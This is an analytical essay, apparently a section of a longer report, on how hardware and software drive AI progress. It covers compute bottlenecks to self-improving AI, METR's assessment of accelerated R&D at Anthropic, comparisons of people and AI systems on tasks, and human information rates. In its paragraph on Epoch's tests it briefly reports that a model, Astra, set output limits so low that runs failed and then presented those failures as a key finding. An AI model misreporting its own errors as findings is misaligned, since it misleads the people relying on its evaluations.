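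Run-time compute makes the hardware bottleneck harder to measure. Training compute alone no longer determines how well a model performs, because a company with spare chips can get better answers from the same model than a customer can afford. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate enormous amounts of text, so the memory wall now also affects part of training.

### Dividing the credit between hardware and software

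Researchers don't observe software progress directly, so they usually estimate it as the improvement left over after accounting for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the way economists estimate technological progress, as the growth in output that extra workers and machines can't explain. If capability C equals software quality A times training compute T, then A is C/T.

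*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, software becomes about 2.8 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year.

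Training compute grows 5-fold a year and software efficiency about 3-fold, so effective compute grows about 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits scaling laws, software accounts for about 40 per cent of that growth and hardware for 60 per cent. The range from Ho and colleagues would put software's share between about a quarter and a half. Cheaper computing accounts for only about 13 per cent of the total growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest of hardware's share.

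### Software gains that need hardware

This division assumes that a better method helps a small model as much as a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that software became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed known improvements from small models and measured how much extra compute each model then needed. These improvements accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others, taken from published work, accounted for less than another factor of 10. Together they explained less than a factor of 100, which left more than 99 per cent of the estimated gain unexplained.

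Gundlach and colleagues found much of the efficiency gain by training models of different sizes. The largest contribution came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which underlies current language models. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale. Allowing for this, the researchers could explain an efficiency gain of about 6,900 times for the largest models. Small models had improved far more slowly than previously assumed.

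The efficiency gain from a new method can depend on the scale at which it is measured, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an old method's error falls as compute^-0.12 and a new method's as compute^-0.15, and that the two perform equally well at one unit of compute. With 10^4 units, the new method matches the old one at 10^5, so it is 10 times as efficient. With 10^8 units, it matches the old one at 10^10, so it is 100 times as efficient. A university working at the smaller scale and a large company working at the larger one could both measure the gain correctly and get results that differ by a factor of 10.

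*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version, in which capability (C) is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. A discovery that raises A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute (T) to use it. Doubling compute to 20 then raises capability to 400. The usual calculation would credit software with a doubling, since C/T has risen from 10 to 20, although only the number of chips changed in this last step.

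Hardware and software may therefore be too interdependent for the 60–40 split to mean much. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a slowdown in compute growth could also slow software progress, so a chip shortage would slow overall progress more than the hardware share suggests. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers found methods that suit large scale because growing compute made those methods worth looking for. If compute stopped growing, they might look for improvements that work at a fixed scale, though nobody knows how many there are.

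### Would scarce compute stall AI that improves itself?

The entanglement matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Forethought estimates that software has room to improve by 12 orders of magnitude, which suggests that the process could go a long way. The main objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so even a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

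Economists express the disagreement with a constant-elasticity production function. Let L be research labour, human or artificial, and K the compute available for experiments, both measured relative to their present amounts. With equal weights, research output is

output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. As σ approaches 1, the formula turns into the square root of L × K. Holding compute fixed at K = 1 and increasing only labour gives these results:

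| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies output by 1 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.5), or just under 2. Adding even more researchers could not raise output beyond double. At σ = 1, the same increase multiplies output by √1,000, or about 32. Automating research would therefore be a modest help at σ = 0.5 but would transform the field at σ = 1.

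With ten times the labour, the rows for 0.8 and 1 are too close to distinguish with any available data, but with a thousand times the labour they differ by nearly a factor of four. Evidence from the early stages of automation therefore can't show whether a bottleneck will appear later.

The results also depend on the weight given to each input. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets σ at 1 for research in general and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of American spending on research and development (R&D). A thousandfold increase in cognitive labour would then multiply research output by about 126. But AI companies spend heavily on chips, so a weight based on R&D in general may not suit their research.

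Some models leave out the need for compute to run experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI labour can replace human labour and assumes that research tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity between 0 and 1. Its model uses compute only to run the AI researchers, so it can't describe a shortage of compute for experiments, which could limit progress even if AI replaced every human researcher.

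### An estimate from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They collected figures on research compute, staff and wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that the more easily compute can replace labour, the more companies should have increased their compute per researcher in response.

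The baseline version gave a σ of about 2.6, which would allow an intelligence explosion on existing chips. But the second gave a σ of about zero, which would rule one out unless compute grew as well.

The two versions measure compute differently. The baseline counts raw computation. The second assumes that useful experiments have to be about as large as the leading models of the day, so it counts how many experiments of that size a company could run. If the price of computation falls tenfold relative to wages and compute per researcher rises a hundredfold, the baseline would put σ at 2, since 100 is 10 squared. But if the leading models have also become 100 times as large, each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. The number of experiments per researcher has not changed with the price, so the second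 version would put σ at zero.

Neither assumption seems right for every kind of research. Researchers use scaling laws partly to extrapolate from small experiments, and many software improvements that work on small models also work on large ones. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the most valuable improvements may look modest until someone tries them at scale. The true σ could plausibly lie anywhere between the two estimates.

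More data of the same kind would not settle the question, because compute, staff, pay and accumulated knowledge all rose together at these companies, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. The four companies are also not fully independent cases, since they buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. And managers buy more compute when they expect it to be useful, so a promising new idea can cause both the purchase and the progress that follows.

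Such data show that the leading developers have consistently chosen to buy vastly more compute, and that their models improved as they did so. They can't show what would have happened if the chips had been unavailable, because no leading company has tried to keep up with the others on a fixed supply. A company could find out by randomly assigning different amounts of compute to its research teams and comparing what they achieve. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

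### The speed-up at Anthropic

Since late 2025, AI has done enough research work at some companies for its effect to be visible. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and saw internal data that few outsiders have seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

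The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate.

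The index covers tasks that a computer can grade, and AI may improve fastest on those. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress than benchmarks suggest. Naam uses little Anthropic data, so the criticism doesn't refute METR's figure, but it is a good reason not to apply "twice as fast" to every kind of ability.

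METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's own use of AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but it warned that this figure is very uncertain (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

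The evidence about individual researchers is weaker. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive if code quality had not changed, but others at METR disagreed.

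Outsiders can check very little of this. In exchange for access, METR agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes a detailed description of the data and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part most relevant to hardware. METR could disclose that it had seen no major bottleneck in training compute, experimental compute, data or algorithms for the next 12 months. It added that it was not confident and that its understanding had changed several times during the work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other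 companies how to go faster.

Hardware could still contribute even if training compute is ruled out, because experiments also use chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for testing their ideas. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55 per cent of the progress. Splitting METR's 80 per cent in that proportion attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to research compute.

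He inferred the growth in research compute from the incentive, without seeing Anthropic's figures. If additional chips were hard to get, the company would have bought fewer, and more of the progress would be due to AI. His argument has some support from a researcher METR interviewed, who described being held up by ideas and compute and no longer by code, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post.

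What METR's result implies about σ also depends on the growth of research compute. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling of speed from additional labour rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. The formula supports this if research compute stayed on its earlier path. Suppose software supplied 40 per cent of progress before the acceleration and hardware supplied 60 per cent, and hardware's contribution did not change. Total progress can then double only if software progress becomes 3.5 times as fast. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, additional labour alone can speed up software progress by at most a factor of 2, so σ would have to be higher.

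But if labour and research compute both grew 3.5-fold, output would grow 3.5-fold at every value of σ, so the acceleration could not be used to estimate σ. METR's lower figure of 1.3 would also weaken Davidson's inference, because it requires software to speed up only 1.75 times, which σ = 0.5 allows. Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and that this was always the most plausible form of the argument.

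### Choosing better experiments

AI could also ease a shortage of compute by wasting less of it. Researchers call the ability to pick informative experiments and interpret them well "research taste", and *TastyBench* describes it as multiplying the efficiency of compute. A researcher who learns as much from one experiment as others learn from two can make the same progress with about half the compute.

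Taste that good doubles K in the production function. With σ at 0.5 and a thousand times the labour, this raises output from about 2 to about 4, and output doubles even at σ = 0. A forecast that treats AI only as additional labour therefore overstates the bottleneck if AI also gets better at choosing experiments.

Research taste probably helps less with experiments on the scale of a leading model, which Whitfill and Wu assume are essential in their second version. If a new method's advantage appears only at large scale, as the transformer's largely did, even a researcher with excellent taste would need a large training run to confirm it.

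## Tests that compare people and AI systems on the same tasks

Scaling laws don't show which jobs a model can do, so researchers also give people and AI systems the same tasks and compare the results. By late 2026, AI had solved problems that generations of mathematicians could not, and had matched professional forecasters. People still did better at much paid work and at judging which research is worth doing. Where people do better, the way AI systems fail often suggests whether more hardware would help.

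### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It holds that certain points where the function equals zero all lie on one line. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reported that two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed the proof the next day.

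Claude can't have memorised the answer, because nobody had one. But it had help from Alpöge, who worked with it for about six weeks and steered it towards certain approaches, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He says it far surpassed him in the final stages. He does not yet understand the whole argument, which would take 16 years to read at one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day.

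Earlier in the year, AI had shown that two other famous conjectures were false. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a map made of polynomials has the same non-zero local scaling factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. By July, a counterexample found with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that people can check the example very quickly, but a brute-force search would almost certainly have missed it. Raw speed therefore can't fully explain the discovery.

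Mathematics suits AI training unusually well because a computer can check a finished proof, so developers can reward a model for millions of correct proofs without paying anyone to mark them. Hindustan Times counts hundreds of long-standing problems that people using AI have solved since September, but the success rate also depends on how many others the models tried and failed to solve. Fixed tests do give a percentage, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model when it came out in autumn 2026, scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

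### Forecasting

Metaculus runs tournaments in which people and AI systems give probabilities for future events. Metaculus (2026) points out that nobody can train a model on the answers, because they don't exist yet. In September 2026 AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in its seasonal Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before.

The human entrants may not have been trying very hard, since they shared a prize of $5,000 and good forecasters can earn far more by betting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one developer of the AI forecaster Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months.

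A separate Metaculus contest pits ten selected professionals against a team of the ten best bots. The bot team's score is zero if the two teams do equally well. The scale is logarithmic, and a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82 per cent of the probability that the professionals gave it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the scores so far:

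| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The bots seemed to get worse during 2025 while AI models were improving, so the questions or the professionals probably changed too. Small changes between seasons therefore mean little, but the jump to near zero is too large to dismiss. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI could surpass the professionals by mid-2027, so a tie in summer 2026 is, if anything, earlier than expected.

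Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the tie depends on choosing good bots for the team.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench, which tests AI models against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a probable tie in July. Some of the test's questions come with the current price on a prediction market. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they saw and that none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster who copied the price would score very well on those questions, so a tie on them is weak evidence about judgement.

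Computation has made up for AI's weaker judgement in forecasting. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen argues that AI's judgement is still worse than a person's, but that judgement matters less than he used to think, because people rely on it when proper analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so it needs fewer short cuts. He has a stake in the technology, but the tournament results fit his account.

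### Unfamiliar games, long software tasks and robots

People used to be clearly better than AI systems at working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and compares the number of actions a system needs with a human baseline. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, objects that Astra ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models on OpenAI's chart ran without one. This is a fair objection to the comparison with older models, but the adapter makes the comparison with people more even, because people also remember what they were thinking a move ago.

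AI has improved quickly at conventional games too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its base difficulty.

Results on long software tasks are impressive but harder to compare with human work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 69.9 per cent on FrontierSWE v2, a test of long programming tasks, up from 56.3 per cent for Fable 5.1. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a demonstration in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, directed more than 1,000 copies of itself and other agents for eight days, and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop. No human team did the same job for comparison. Hardware clearly helps with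 this kind of task if the work can be divided, because a company with enough chips can run a thousand agents at once.

AI systems have improved fastest at physical manipulation. RoboDojo tests how well an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, against 27.6 for Fable 5.1, and beat most systems built specifically for robots. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic also showed the model controlling real robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. None of these results includes a human score, so they don't show how far machines still are from human dexterity.

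Both models controlled the same simulated robot, so better arms or motors can't explain the improvement. Chips could still limit robots because of the memory wall. At 12.5 milliseconds per token, as in the earlier single-user example, a controller that needed 20 tokens per movement could make only four movements a second, too few to catch a falling cup. Faster memory or a smaller model would fix that, so this part of the human lead seems partly due to hardware.

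### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators compare each AI result with the work that a paid professional delivered, and count it as a success if it is at least as good. When the test came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects (6 of them). About eight months later Fable 5, an earlier version of the same model, reached 15.8 per cent (about 38 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also ran with better supporting software, which accounts for some of the gain.

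The professionals in effect score 100 per cent, because their own work is the standard. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of it too.

AI systems find longer assignments even harder. GDPx, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis published in November 2026, consists of tasks in simulated workplaces with a default limit of eight hours. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reported that the best model completed 12 per cent of the tasks and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. One finance task requires the model to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files, whereas older tests of office work put all the necessary information in the prompt.

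Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Staff marked each result against the criteria they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the criteria on average in the October 2026 round, which covered six models and 11 tasks. In a pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. More chips would not have prevented that mistake, because Astra had set the limit itself.

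In November, Hong (2026) again found, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the index does not measure something that matters at work. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the contractor also fell short of the employee standard.

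A model can meet 82 per cent of the criteria overall and still complete no task, because completing a task requires meeting all of its criteria. Suppose a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 82 per cent, it would meet all ten only 14 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it would do so 60 per cent of the time. Real failures probably cluster, but the example shows how modest improvements could make many tasks automatable within a short period. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If the organisers drop tasks that AI passes, a score of zero on the rest is partly a result of that selection.

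The gap between Fable and Astra seems more likely to come from different training than from different hardware, because the two models have equal benchmark scores but differ by 17 points on work tasks. Hardware could still explain the gap, since neither company has disclosed how much compute it used to train its model.

### Judging what is worth researching

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' results as if reviewing them for the conference.

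The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clearly rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to the human authors' own, then abandoned them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out flaws that the human graders later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

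Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent and hours remaining, so a shortage of computation at run time can't explain the failures. A larger model might have had better judgement, but so might a model of the same size with better training. A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

The graders may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. They had also spent months on their own papers, while the agents had six days. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. These caveats explain the low marks more easily than the unused budget.

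In *TASTE*, a smaller test of one part of a researcher's judgement, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human expert and 50 per cent for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

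With 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about 5 points either way, so the decline may not be real. The lack of improvement is more informative, because the newer models are much better at mathematics and programming. However, a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had used little text and no web search. Nobody has yet given the models enough run-time compute to rule out the possibility that more of it would raise their scores.

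TASTE also can't detect judgement better than the experts'. Anthropic explains that human opinion is the only available standard for the tasks that are hardest to verify, so the researchers chose pairs on which people agreed. A model that correctly rated an unfashionable proposal as promising would lose marks. AI does better when it is scored on results. In Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal, which scores the outcome of experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

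### Checkable and open-ended tasks

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they doubt forecasts of explosive progress that rely on results from easily verified tasks. The UK AI Security Institute similarly says that AI already matches experts in some domains where performance is easy to assess, but needs further advances before it can reliably automate most intellectual work.

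A plausible reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof immediately, but not a wise choice of research question, whose value may take years to appear. More hardware lets a developer run more training, but it doesn't provide an immediate reward for choosing questions well.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan rely largely on the test by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three helped to write and which covers only one moment. The TASTE rerun supports their claim, since scores for mathematics rose sharply while those for research judgement did not. The Remote Labor Index is evidence against it, since scores on fairly messy work rose sixfold in about eight months. Once a model scores 98 per cent on a mathematics test, the test can't measure further progress, so nobody can properly compare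 the two rates of improvement.

Some observers also see less of a gap in ordinary use. The academic Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would need only 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas, chose a service for equipment sales staff, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. He calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Whether anyone buys the service will be a much better test than his impression, but the result will take time.

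### How the scores can mislead

A model may have seen a test's questions during training. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, raised the share of unpublished questions in its index from 20 to 45 per cent in autumn 2026 to discourage memorisation, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Forecasting questions and unpublished papers avoid the problem, but they are slow or expensive to mark.

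Grading is also unreliable. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, expert graders agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time on a reference set, so a small lead for people or AI systems is weak evidence that either is better.

Cost can change how a test result should be interpreted. On one version of the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same score, but Fable cost $7.63 per task and Astra $3.26. People usually cost more than AI systems, but a low price per attempt may not save money if many attempts fail. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. An agent that charged $95 per attempt and succeeded 15.8 per cent of the time would cost about $600 per acceptable project, and the client would still have to identify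 the acceptable ones.

The choice of tasks can favour either side. Tests that a computer can mark favour AI, because developers can train on similar problems. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that existing benchmarks lean heavily towards abilities that AI has already mastered. But designers also look for tasks that the latest models fail, because a benchmark that models pass easily is no use for tracking progress. Even good results on work tests would leave much unmeasured. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most jobs.

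### Learning from less, and learning on the job

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day, a fairly generous estimate, encounters about 220 million words by the age of 20. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, nearly 5,000 times as many. The comparison leaves out everything else a child sees and does, and it ignores that Chinchilla's training text covered far more subjects than anyone could read about. Still, no model trained only on as many words as a person encounters would come close to the leading models.

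The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted gives an idea of how much hardware could help. For Chinchilla, it predicts a loss of about 1.9, close to the minimum of 1.69. With a person's 220 million words, or about 300 million tokens, the predicted loss is about 3.4 even if the model has unlimited parameters:

1.69 + 411/(3 × 10^8)^0.28 = 3.4

Making the model larger therefore can't compensate for the missing text. The formula assumes that training goes through the text only once, and it is less reliable for amounts of text so far below those the researchers used. More passes, which take more compute, would help somewhat. But most of people's lead seems to depend on how the brain learns and what it inherits, so closing it would require a better training method.

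Whether that matters depends on the task. Developers can use more text where it is plentiful, but not for a company's unwritten habits or a field with only a few examples. Mineault and colleagues argue that AI's abilities are uneven partly because its training lacks information about brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. These include lifelong learning, memory for particular events, and awareness of one's own thinking. They propose collecting this information from brains, which would make the unevenness more a data problem than a hardware problem.

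A new employee also keeps learning after being hired. A typical language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so it learns on the job mainly by keeping notes or holding earlier text in its key-value cache. The ARC-AGI-3 result shows that models can learn a new game this way. But an employee who takes in 40,000 tokens of text on each of 250 working days accumulates 10 million tokens in a year. At the rate that Patel and Singh calculated for Llama 3 70B, caching them would take 3,350 gigabytes, the memory of about 18 B200 chips.

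A large company could afford a bigger cache for some jobs, and cheaper memory would make one affordable for more. But the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did not follow explicit rules about page limits and how long to explore during a six-day project, so a bigger cache might only preserve instructions that the model fails to follow.

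## How fast people take in and give out information

If people still judge research better than machines do, and machines read and calculate faster, a partnership could use both strengths. Its speed would depend partly on how fast a person can take in and give out information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews measurements made over most of a century and concludes that this rate is about 10 bits per second in almost everything people do.

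### How to measure a person in bits per second

The measurement starts from the range of things a person might do next. If each possible action i has probability p_i, an observer's uncertainty about what will happen, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i bits

Eight equally likely actions give 3 bits. Two actions give only 0.29 bits if one of them has a 95 per cent chance, because the observer could nearly always guess right. The information that a person conveys is the entropy of the actions minus the part that is noise:

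information = H(actions) − H(actions, given the task and everything that came before)

The second term measures what remains unpredictable about a person's actions even when you know exactly what they should do, such as their typing errors. It is zero when they perform perfectly.

The answer depends on how finely the observer divides up the actions, since recording a finger's position to the micrometre gives far more entropy than recording it to the centimetre. Zheng and Meister get round this by considering only people with a definite task. When a typist copies a manuscript, pressing a different key changes the result, but pressing the same key a millisecond later does not, so the timing counts as noise. An expert types 120 words a minute, or 2 a second:

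2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English is so predictable that each character carries about 1 bit of information. A typist who enters 10 characters per second therefore conveys about 10 bits per second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.8 bits and the typist would convey nearly 48 bits per second. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

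The New York Times (2024) cites a study in which 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 51 words a minute, which is about 4 bits per second.

### Other tasks

Zheng and Meister applied the same method to games, memory contests and laboratory experiments:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (1,467 in 5 minutes) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
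| Top-level Tetris | about 7 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10 to 12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |

The Rubik's Cube is the most useful of these examples because it separates taking in information from acting on it. It has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or about 2^65, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in about another 7. Competitors divide their time roughly equally between looking and moving. If slow fingers were the limit, inspection should take only a small fraction of the total time.

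The time cube solvers must spend remembering what they saw is unlikely to explain their rate of taking in information. Card memorisers are at least as fast, even though they must remember the order of the cards for five minutes before recalling it, far longer than cube solvers must remember the cube. But both tasks require memory, so the cube task may still measure how fast people memorise rather than how fast they see.

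The highest figures in the table are probably too high. The figure of 39 bits per second for speech does not account for much of what makes language predictable, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) gives 39 as the rate at the level of sounds and cites an estimate of about 13 at the level of words. The range for reading is based on the assumption that the eyes take in seven to nine new letters at every pause. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction, which at 1 bit per character is only about 20 bits per second.

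Other laboratory studies found even lower rates. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing with a mouse conveyed 5 to 6 bits per second. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* estimated the capacity of cognitive control, the mental process that directs other mental processes, at 3 to 4 bits per second. Several of the rates in the table belong to champions, so 10 bits per second seems about right for a skilled person working at full effort and too high for everyone else.

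### A factor of 100 million

The senses take in far more information than people give out. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 × 10^9. Zheng and Meister round this to 10^9 and divide it by the 10 bits per second that people give out. They say the resulting ratio, 10^8, may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

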